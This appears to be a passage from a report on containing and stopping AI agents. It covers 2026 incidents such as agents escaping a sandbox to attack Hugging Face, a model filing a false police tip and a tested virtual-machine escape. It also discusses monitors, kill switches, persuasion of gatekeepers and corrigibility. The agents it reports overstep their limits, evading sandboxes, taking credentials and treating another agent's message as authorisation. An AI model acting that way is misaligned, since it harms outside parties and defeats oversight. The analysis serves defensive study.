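| October 8 | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The submission date is well supported, because the police found the tip in their own records after Anthropic told them about it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that the discovery date comes from what Anthropic told the police. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, which it reported nine days later. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes a spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, as saying that immediate disclosure was "not optional".

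The police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip from the start. The police had no reason to investigate one more piece of spam, and the run would not have looked like an attack to Anthropic. The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

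Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis could change this view. If Anthropic is right, a monitor that searched the chain of thought for deceptive intent would have found nothing. Recognizing the harm required considering what the form was for and who would read it.

Anthropic's other cases would probably have been easier to spot. Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude can't finish a task as given and works around a restriction. For example, while trying to identify where a photograph was taken, Claude Mythos 5 got data from a local government's map by a route the site's ordinary page did not offer. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after the university's public analysis tool returned an error. In both cases, a monitor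 could look for a failed request followed by success through an unusual route.

Mistakes with forms leave fewer such signs. An unreleased model submitted a real government form several times when the practice copy failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it sent the form because it expected one more confirmation page. Its reasoning could have looked fully consistent with those instructions until it submitted the form.

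Anthropic judges that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions it reported earlier in the year. That fairly describes the known effects, but there may be cases nobody has found. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an expert cited by Reuters suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. The number of known incidents depends on how hard developers have looked as well as on how often models misbehave.

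Anthropic stopped the testing process behind the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic but protects outsiders even when a monitor fails to recognise a harmful action.

### Legible reasoning, retained logs and outside access

A rule that developers must keep reasoning legible would protect the most informative record of what an agent is planning, but it would be hard to write well. A regulator would need a test of legibility, and developers might pass a crude one by training models to produce tidy text. A strict rule could also forbid designs that reason outside text, even if they were faster or cheaper. Training against misaligned behaviour can conflict with keeping reasoning useful to monitors. OpenAI's plan includes reward models that discourage such behaviour during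 training, and if these score the chain of thought as well as the actions, they could make the text less informative.

A better rule for now would have developers measure monitorability before each release, publish the result and explain any decline. OpenAI's statement about Astra suggests that at least one developer can do some of this. Outsiders would need to be able to repeat the measurement, because developers have an interest in a good result.

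Feng and colleagues argue that the law should concentrate on reporting about sandbox health rather than on showing an agent's thoughts, because few developers do the former, while many already do the latter because users like it. This argument is sensible for what users see on screen, but less convincing for the underlying reasoning, because a developer can show users a pleasant summary while the full text becomes less informative.

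The evidence for retaining logs is stronger. Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents by reviewing old transcripts, including some from January and April. A company that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have lost those, and would have lost the record of the false police tip before anyone noticed the tip.

Keeping logs creates a privacy risk because they can contain customers' documents, passwords and conversations, and a large store of them is an attractive target for thieves. Linking runs to find patterns adds to the risk, because it connects records that a customer may have expected to stay separate. Internal tests usually contain much less customer data and caused most of the known incidents, so developers could reasonably keep test logs for years and customer logs for much shorter periods. Test logs still need protection, since agents may have copied strangers' data into them.

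Developers have reasons to resist giving outsiders access. A competitor could use full chains of thought to train its own model, and transcripts of an intrusion may reveal weaknesses in the victim's systems. Anthropic withheld the names of most organisations in its October report partly to avoid revealing such weaknesses and partly because the organisations had asked it to. Supervised inspection on the developer's premises reduces these risks. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI under roughly these conditions, though OpenAI set the limits of what they examined.

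People whose systems an agent has touched have a claim to the part of the transcript that concerns them, and they could receive it soon after the developer finds it. Sharing it would reveal little about how the model works and would let Philadelphia's police judge for themselves whether Claude was inventing an example or trying to mislead them.

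## Can containment suffice for a system that plans?

Monitors miss things and people read few transcripts, so for part of the time a sandbox has to protect outsiders without help. Containment would suffice if the sandbox prevented serious harm by itself, whatever the model's aims and whether or not anyone was watching. The argument that it can't has four premises:

1. A useful system needs a channel to the outside world.
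2. Any channel gives the system more reach than its designers intended.
3. A capable planner under pressure will find the extra reach and use it.
4. Defenders can't close every such route first.

If all four premises are true, a capable system that people use for long enough will get past its limits. But the premises are very general, and a developer only needs one of them to be false for its own system.

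### Air gaps and narrow outputs

One objection to the first premise is that the channel could be removed. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, as saying that air gaps are no longer optional for such tests. The models would then run on the isolated system along with their tools.

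An air gap suits tests better than products. A hacking test mainly produces a score and a record of how the model earned it, and a person can carry both out of the room. An agent that answers customers' email can't work behind an air gap because it needs a network connection.

Developers can also keep the channel but make it very narrow. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can convey one of 1,024 messages (2¹⁰) and twenty can convey one of about a million. Twenty answers are far too few to smuggle out a working program, but they are enough to pick one item from a long list, such as which company to buy. The remaining risk is that people act on a bad answer.

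A few jobs allow a wider output. If a system only proves mathematical theorems, a small program can check its output and discard anything that isn't a valid proof. For most of the work companies want from agents, though, the first premise is true.

### Small interfaces

The second premise has plenty of support. Claude Cowork's allowlist included one address the product needed, which also allowed uploads to strangers' accounts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic concluded that opening a project deserves as much suspicion as a request from the internet. In October 2026, Willison described a flaw in ChatGPT that let code in a sandboxed preview reach a user's private data, partly through a component for displaying mathematics. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

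In each case, the channel had functions its designers had overlooked. The best response is to build an interface with so few functions that engineers can check them all. A test by the security firm Trail of Bits gives this some support. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a tester asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine and read a file on the host computer.

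The tester counts three escapes, although the first was a near miss that crashed the host. After an update, the model escaped through flaws whose fixes had not reached the tester's version of Linux. The tester then installed the newest virtual machine software and removed the features it didn't need. The model worked for about twelve hours, abandoned several approaches that failed, and escaped again using previously unknown flaws.

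The model did worse against Firecracker, virtual machine software designed for security with few functions to attack. It crashed the host but did not escape, though the tester thinks it might have with more time. This was one person's experiment on one computer, but the difference is what one would expect if unnecessary functions cause much of the risk. According to a comment under Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a maintainer of the ordinary software said one of the flaws was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and 2003.

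For some small programs, engineers can prove mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. Such a proof would rule out many of the flaws that the model exploited, but it can't show that the specification was wise. Cowork's filter did what its designers had specified when it let the stolen files through. A small, verified interface therefore weakens the second premise considerably, but people can still misjudge what a permitted function allows.

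### Aligned models and the phishing exercise

The third premise claims both that a capable model will find a route and that the model will use it. The Trail of Bits test is good evidence for the first claim only, because the tester had told the model to escape. The 2026 incidents support the second claim, since agents used routes without permission.

An aligned model might find a route out of its sandbox and leave it alone, or report it. This is a reasonable hope, and OpenAI's experiments with stricter instructions suggest that developers can make misconduct much rarer. But safety would then depend on the model's aims, so containment alone would not be sufficient.

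Alignment also has a gap that containment can fill. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts when given a malicious prompt that read like routine setup instructions. Anthropic's defences inside the model are designed to catch actions that the user didn't want, but here the user had typed the instructions.

The 96% rate applies to one well-written prompt, so it is weak evidence about phishing in general. But Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case, because they either keep the credentials out of Claude's reach or block the outgoing message. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, makes the same distinction in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, where he calls guardrails "etiquette" and access control "law".

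Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate in getting harmful code to run in Claude Code's auto mode, in which another model approves or blocks the agent's commands. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials.

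These cases are strong evidence that containment is necessary, but they don't show that it is sufficient. An attacker who knew of an approved address that accepted uploads could have told Claude to send the credentials there. Keeping the credentials out of the sandbox is the safer of Anthropic's two limits because it works even if the other one fails.

### Defenders with the same models

The fourth premise depends on attackers finding flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Defenders can use capable models too. Trail of Bits, for example, received its access to GPT 5.6-Cyber through a joint project with OpenAI that helps maintainers secure open-source software, and the tester reported the new flaws to the maintainers. Defenders also have some advantages. They can attack their own sandbox for weeks before an agent enters it, remove whatever they don't need and limit how long each agent runs.

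However, a model that is better at finding flaws won't help defenders who install the fixes months late. In the second Trail of Bits escape, the fixes already existed but had not reached the tester's computer. The developers of one component had not marked their fix as security-related, so nobody had a particular reason to hurry it.

OpenAI had similar trouble. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* reports that an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk about preventing almost exactly this kind of incident two weeks before it happened. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

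Defenders are also at a disadvantage when a developer first tests a new model. Nobody outside the company has an equally capable model yet, so the maintainers of the sandbox software can't have used one to look for flaws. The developer could have the new model attack a copy of the sandbox, but doing this safely would require another sandbox. Searching for flaws with the previous model beforehand helps, but it may miss some that the new model will find.

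### Bad sandboxes or a bad idea

Security experts disagree about how much the events of summer 2026 reveal about sandboxes in general. Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told TechTarget that the incident did not challenge traditional assumptions about sandboxing. He saw "a sandbox with a hole" and a system that nobody seemed to be monitoring. In the same article, the consultant Jen Waltz said that the sandbox worked as designed and the environment around it failed. They draw nearly the same lesson, but Mogull's description is better because the package service was part of what separated the agents from the internet.

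In a comment that Willison quotes, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek goes further and says that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have broken out in the same way and attacked most networks. He offers no test of this. If he is right, the incident is better evidence about OpenAI's sandbox than about the newest models.

Schneier on Security reports the Trail of Bits finding under the words "It won't work". The post quotes the warning about off-the-shelf virtual machines but omits the Firecracker result, which makes the finding look broader than it was. Some readers replied that virtual machines were never meant as sandboxes and that people had chosen the wrong tool. They may be right about the original purpose, but Trail of Bits calls a virtual machine the generally accepted solution, so if it is the wrong tool, many sandboxes are badly built.

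Green raises a different problem, which better containment of each agent would not solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that personal agents connected by email and shared documents could spread instructions to one another, as OpenAI's agents did through their package service. Such instructions would act as a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Green adds that OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, though he knows of no case outside the laboratory.

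Imperfect containment could stop such a worm. If it started with one agent and each affected agent passed the instructions to 1.5 others on average, the tenth round would affect about 58 new agents (1.5¹⁰). If limits on messages reduced the average to 0.8, the outbreak would die out after reaching about five agents in all (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). But no single company could easily enforce such limits, because the agents would belong to many people.

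These positions are mostly compatible. Mogull is talking about one badly run environment, Trail of Bits about a common type of product, and Green about the connections between sandboxes. It is still unclear whether a well-built sandbox would hold while letting its agent do useful work. The Firecracker result suggests that it might, at least for some time and against current models. OpenAI's record is a reason for caution, because its sandbox failed even though the company had money, expert staff and earlier warnings. Even if a better sandbox is possible, companies in a hurry may not build it.

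### The 2021 impossibility proof

A mathematical proof could make this dispute irrelevant. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment of a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any person, is impossible in principle.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. No procedure can do this correctly for every program. Suppose someone had a perfect checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it won't. The checker would be wrong about this program, so it can't be perfect.

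Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always determine whether running a program R on an input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I without affecting the outside world and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.
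4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

In this argument, containment is a second program, Control, which blocks R if R would do harm and otherwise lets it run. Control depends on Harm, which can't exist, so Control can't exist either. The last step is to assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and could act harmfully. If so, no single procedure can contain it in every case.

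Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions of their paper. In the first version (2016), they wrote that containment was impossible, but in the abstract of the 2021 version they say this only of "total" containment. In the later version they also accept approximate solutions, with an error rate that could be as small as one likes but never zero, which would be good enough for engineering purposes.

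Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a broader result about which properties of programs are undecidable, to argue that nobody could always determine whether a machine is superintelligent. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes this, finding that the theorem can't be used in general to settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent or contained. His objection matters less for the four steps above, which rely directly on the halting problem.

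### One restricted system

A developer doesn't need a procedure that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares the result to one in mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can often show what a particular program will do, especially if they wrote it to make this easier.

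CSER adds that developers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This helps less with a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. But the sandbox around the agent is itself a fairly stable program, so engineers can try to prove that it blocks certain actions whatever the agent does, without predicting what the agent will do.

In the proof, a procedure called Harm has to predict whether a program will ever do damage. A sandbox can instead refuse a forbidden action when the program requests it. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program, T, and harms people if T stops. If the sandbox has no connection through which HaltHarm could hurt anyone, it doesn't matter whether T stops. A time limit also helps, because running T for an hour shows whether it stops within that hour. A real sandbox may also block many harmless actions, which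 makes it less useful but no less safe, whereas the proof's Control procedure has to allow all of them.

In the proof, harm is a single, clearly labelled operation, which makes it easier to recognize than it is in practice. A real agent might use the same upload function to publish a sales chart or a customer database. The sandbox would have to distinguish between the two, a hard practical problem that the proof barely addresses.

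### People as a channel

Even with a perfect technical barrier, the people around it can change the rules. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky writes that when people suggested developers could simply keep an AI isolated in a computer, he usually replied that humans are not secure systems. He says he began his AI-box role-plays after hearing the suggestion yet again.

After he won the first two games, other people offered him thousands of dollars to play again. According to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, he played three more, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. He won three of the five games in total. If these gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, which is so wide that it provides almost no information.

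Other players have had mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper let the AI out. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage describes games on both sides and proposes changes to the rules. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a failed attempt as the AI. One reader of that post suggests that a gatekeeper need only decide in advance to refuse everything and then sit through two boring hours.

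The rules also make the game a poor model of a real laboratory. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours, while a real one could walk away or ask a colleague. But the player in the AI's role may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a real system might do both. Yudkowsky's secrecy rule makes it impossible to check which of these differences mattered.

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published better evidence on persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

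| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI model raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

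The AI models' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they produced. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, so a gatekeeper can't count on noticing when a model is wrong.

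This is strong evidence about conversations between strangers on public policy, but only indirect evidence about gatekeepers. Moving someone a few points on a scale, or getting 21 pence from them, is much easier than getting a trained employee to open a sandbox. The participants had no instructions to resist and little to lose. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, although a gatekeeper may only need to stay convinced long enough to approve a request.

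The experiments suggest an easy precaution, which is for developers to limit the length and speed of a model's messages to anyone who can change its permissions. The model might still be as persuasive as an expert debater, so it would probably help more to require that a second person, who hasn't spoken to the model, agree to any change.

### Ten thousand runs

A sandbox that holds in nearly every run can still be almost certain to fail at least once over many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 0.1% chance of failure and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 50% at 693 runs and reaches about 99.995% at 10,000. Over those 10,000 runs, a developer should expect about ten failures.

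Containment would have to fail only about once in a million runs to keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs at 1%. Two layers that each fail once in a thousand runs would achieve this if they failed independently. They may not fail independently if they depend on the same kernel, because one kernel flaw could open both.

The runs may not be independent either, which can make a first failure less likely or more likely. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the sandbox has a flaw every agent will find, and that it otherwise never fails. The average failure rate is still 0.1% per run, and the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs is also only 0.1%, but if the flaw exists, all 10,000 runs will fail. Anthropic's July review found a milder form of this clustering, since four of its six runs affected the same organisation.

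Shared information makes a first failure more likely. If each run has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 500 runs is about 39%. If agents in the first 100 runs leave notes that raise the rate to 1% for the remaining 400, that chance rises to about 98%. A developer who measured the rate with isolated agents would not predict this increase.

It is hard to tell from measurements which pattern applies. Anthropic reports that on one test of prompt injection, attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate would rise to about 9.5% after 100 of them. The lower figure might mean that some cases resist every attempt, but it could also come from rounding, because a true rate of 0.06% would be reported as 0.1% and would rise to only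 about 5.8%.

The figure of ten expected failures also assumes that nobody intervenes after the first. If the developer notices the first failure immediately and halts every other run, there may be only one. But OpenAI's tests were still running weeks after its agents first reached the internet.

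## Where a running system can still be stopped

If OpenAI had halted its agents in May 2026, when staff first saw one of them reach the internet, the July intrusion into Hugging Face would probably not have happened. A stop point is a moment and a place at which someone can halt a system before a given harm occurs. It stays open only while this condition holds:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

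Suppose the coding agent will delete a customer database in 30 minutes. A monitor takes 10 minutes to detect the problem, an engineer takes 20 to decide what to do, and the shutdown takes 5. That adds up to 35 minutes, so the database is lost even though every step worked. If the engineer is allowed to pause the agent before investigating, the decision might take only 2 minutes, and the database is saved.

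The condition applies to one harm at a time, so a shutdown can come too late to protect the first victim but still protect the second. Raftari uses the term "intervention latency" for cases where harm happens before people can stop the system. He proposes that developers compare the shortest observed time to harm with the time that alerts and stops take under a realistic workload. The shortest time matters more than the average because many agents run at once. If one run in 100 reaches a harmful action within 20 minutes, a developer with 1,000 runs should expect ten such runs, however slow the typical run is.

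### Stopping, isolating, revoking and undoing

Stopping a system ends its run, while isolating it cuts its connections but may leave it running. Revoking takes away a credential, and undoing repairs damage. OpenAI needed all four on July 19 and 20, when it ended the ExploitGym runs, blocked outgoing traffic from its research environment, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected machines.

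None of these measures can replace the others. After an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the message board, stopping that agent would not have taken them away from the agents that had read them. Agents had also left a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds, and ending a run at OpenAI would not have removed it.

Revoking access can fail too. On July 19, agents in a separate run used material that earlier agents had left behind to create new administrator credentials. Deleting individual accounts would not have kept them out while they could still create more.

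Isolation is often the better first step when investigators need evidence, since shutting a machine down can erase its memory. It also gives responders time to decide what to do next. But it doesn't protect files the agent can reach inside its workspace, and nobody can undo the disclosure of private data.

### OpenAI's warnings and decisions

Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings before then.

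| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed | Days from July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued | 46 before |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | 14 before |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken control of the package service | Responders took the service offline | 6 before |
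| July 7 | The known routes were closed | Cyber evaluations resumed | 4 before |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs | 8 after |

The first three warnings gave OpenAI between 6 and 46 days before the intrusion, and ending an evaluation takes hours at most. The failure therefore seems to have been in how OpenAI decided to respond to the warnings rather than in detection.

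That is only partly right for May, because one team noticed the forbidden access and a different team later had to decide what to do. If detection means that someone with the authority to stop a run knows enough to do so, OpenAI had not really detected the problem in May. Raftari blames the inability to turn scattered evidence into an alert that requires interrupting a run, and he recommends a named incident commander who can pause related runs across teams.

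Detection failed after agents got back on the internet on July 8. OpenAI's next alert that led to a stop came 11 days later.

The June 27 decision looks worse in hindsight than it was. Scanning a network is normal behaviour in a hacking test, and the on-call staff did not know that agents would attack another company two weeks later. They had to weigh a guaranteed delay against an unlikely disaster. Suppose one such alert in 100 comes before a serious intrusion, and each stop loses a day of testing. Stopping every time is worthwhile if an intrusion does more harm than losing 100 days of testing. The July intrusion probably did OpenAI more harm than that, counting the later pauses, but few people would have expected so much harm in June.

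But the staff did know that agents were using the package service to get into the rest of the network. Together with the forbidden internet access in May, that was a fairly strong reason to stop, even without knowing what would happen next.

The decision to resume tests on July 7 is the hardest to excuse. By then, responders had found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents controlled the service. They closed the routes they had found, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so a quick check might have suggested that the repair had worked. Agents got through less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Raftari argues that tests should resume only after a supervised attack on the new controls and evidence that those controls address the cause of the failure.

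OpenAI's judgement differs slightly between two documents it published on August 26. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses "should have". "Should have" seems fairer for July 7, and "could have" is about right for June 27.

The response on July 19 was much faster but still took five and a half hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they can establish that the alert is false. Under that rule, a pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

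But the responders would also have needed to know what to pause. The alert concerned unusual account activity, and OpenAI linked it to ExploitGym only later. It is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, which should shorten this step. Stopping everything took much longer in July. OpenAI reported the model family shut down by July 23 and ended all training and use of the main research model on July 25. It then found and shut down another version from the same family on July 29.

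### From training to the victim's server

A developer has several chances to stop a system, and they close at different times.

| Stop point | Who controls it | When it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer | When training has begun to reward the behaviour |
| Before a run | The developer and any outside test supplier | At the agent's first action |
| Tool call | Whoever operates the runtime | When the runtime carries out the call |
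| Credential | Whoever issued it | When the agent has used it to copy data or get another credential |
| Network | The developer or the company hosting the sandbox | When the harmful request has left |
| Computing hardware | The operator of the data centre | When the harm no longer depends on those machines |
| Outside hosts and victims | The owners of those systems | When the damage is permanent |

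Stopping before training leaves the least to undo, but developers have the least evidence at that point because nobody has seen the new model act. They can reconsider as training proceeds. OpenAI is setting thresholds to decide whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during training or wait until the next training run. Its research model probed its environment more often as training went on, so a threshold on that trend might have caught the behavior early.

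Before a run starts, a person can test the network connection, confirm the targets and withdraw unnecessary credentials without having to act faster than the agent. This was the best time to prevent the incidents in Irregular's tests, where the internet connection was already live when the agents started.

Once a run has begun, the runtime can hold each tool call until a person or an automated check approves it. The developer can also cut off the system's access by revoking any credentials that the developer controls. Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session its own limited token, which it can revoke without affecting the user's login. OpenAI could not revoke the Hugging Face credentials that its agents had found, so it had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response to the incident.

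Operators can also stop a system at the network, which is less precise but useful when nobody knows which run is responsible. Blocking all outgoing traffic restricts every agent at once, including those that no monitor has flagged, but it also interrupts agents that aren't causing the problem. Cutting power to the hardware goes further and works even if the software doesn't respond to commands, but it can destroy evidence and halt unrelated work on the same machines.

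Raftari recommends that shutdown mechanisms and logs rely on accounts and machines that the agent can't reach. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the system that raised the alarm was not fully out of their reach. A kill switch failed in a later incident in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

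Outside hosts and victims are the last to get a chance to stop an agent, and they know the least about it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, without knowing that an AI model had written it. Outsiders can't detect an agent until it reaches them, while its developer may have had weeks of warning. A developer that relies on outsiders to stop its agents is therefore relying on the people with the least time and information.

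Developers can shorten the time needed to decide on a stop by making it the default. Raftari's design checks each action against an authorisation lease, which is a temporary permission. If nobody renews a 15-minute lease, the agent loses its permission within 15 minutes, even if everyone is asleep. OpenAI is working on a similar mechanism that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond. These defaults can interrupt a harmless job when an employee is absent, but that seems acceptable for high-risk tests.

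In an earlier case, OpenAI paused access to an internal model after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a mathematical conjecture, and a limited group was using it under monitoring. The small scale helped, because there were few sessions to watch and few people to interrupt. OpenAI built new tests from the behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's revised monitor tracks where a whole session is heading and can pause it if the model seems to be getting around an instruction.

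### Approval by people and by programs

A permission request always meets the timing condition, because the agent waits for the answer. But however long it waits, a tired user can still approve a harmful action. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests, and their attention fell, a problem known as approval fatigue.

To measure how serious the problem is, which the approval rate can't show, Raftari suggests mixing forbidden or ambiguous requests in with the normal ones and recording how many the reviewer refuses, how long each decision takes and how heavy the workload is. He adds that reviewers need a short description of the proposed action, a target they can verify and enough time to examine both.

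Anthropic's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so a user who used to see 100 a day would see 16. People probably read 16 requests more carefully than 100, but the 84% figure doesn't measure the quality of their decisions.

Experienced users tend to interrupt the agent instead of checking each step, so they again have to stop it before it does harm. Interrupting works well when the agent spends an hour rewriting the wrong file, but hardly at all when it deletes something in a second.

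Programs can review actions without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions before they happen and catches about 83% of the overeager ones, meaning those that go further than the user wanted. The protection this gives depends partly on what happens after a catch. Suppose an agent attempts five overeager actions, and the reviewer has an independent 83% chance of catching each. The chance that at least one gets through is about 61% if a catch blocks only that action, but 17% if the first catch stops the agent.

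| Response to a catch | Chance that at least one action gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the run continue | 61% | 0.85 |
| Block the action and end the run | 17% | 0.2 |

Ending the run is much safer in this example because the agent can't keep trying, but it also means a single false alarm stops harmless work. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a harmless run of 100 actions has about a 63% chance of ending early (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Raftari therefore uses two thresholds. A moderate estimated risk pauses the run for review, and a high one ends that run and any related runs. Developers would have to set both thresholds before the test and measure how often each stops harmless work.

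OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding product, which checks tool calls that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user. When the company tried it on records of the Hugging Face intrusion, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. That is encouraging, though the agents in those records were not trying to get past this reviewer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that broad monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use being monitored.

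### The off-switch game

All these stop points are easier to use if the system has no reason to resist them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies this incentive using a model in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

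Suppose an agent thinks its planned action has an 80% chance of helping its user by 10 points and a 20% chance of harming the user by 20 points. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a careful user who allows the action only if it would help, the average is 8 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0). The agent does best by letting the user control the off switch, because it learns from the user's decision whether the action would help.

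The result depends on the user's judgement and the agent's uncertainty. If a tired user approves 93% of requests at random, waiting is worth only about 3.7 (0.93 × 4), less than the 4 from acting at once. Real users are surely better than random, but approval fatigue weakens both the protection that asking provides and the agent's reason to ask. An agent that is sure its action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect reviewer, and loses if the reviewer makes mistakes.

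A stronger objection is that the robot in the game has the same goal as the person. An agent whose only goal is to pass its test gains nothing from being stopped. If finishing is worth 10 to it and being stopped is worth 0, it has a reason to avoid the switch even when the person wants to stop it.

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion don't fit either picture neatly. They put the test ahead of other people's property, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. One agent paused over whether an attack was authorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. An agent's willingness to wait for approval is therefore useful only if the agent knows who is allowed to give it.

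Corrigibility is the broader aim of building systems that accept correction, including shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues considered giving an agent just enough reward for being switched off that it is indifferent between stopping and continuing. Such an agent has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one or to make sure that any new agents it creates have a switch. They found no proposal that met all of their requirements.

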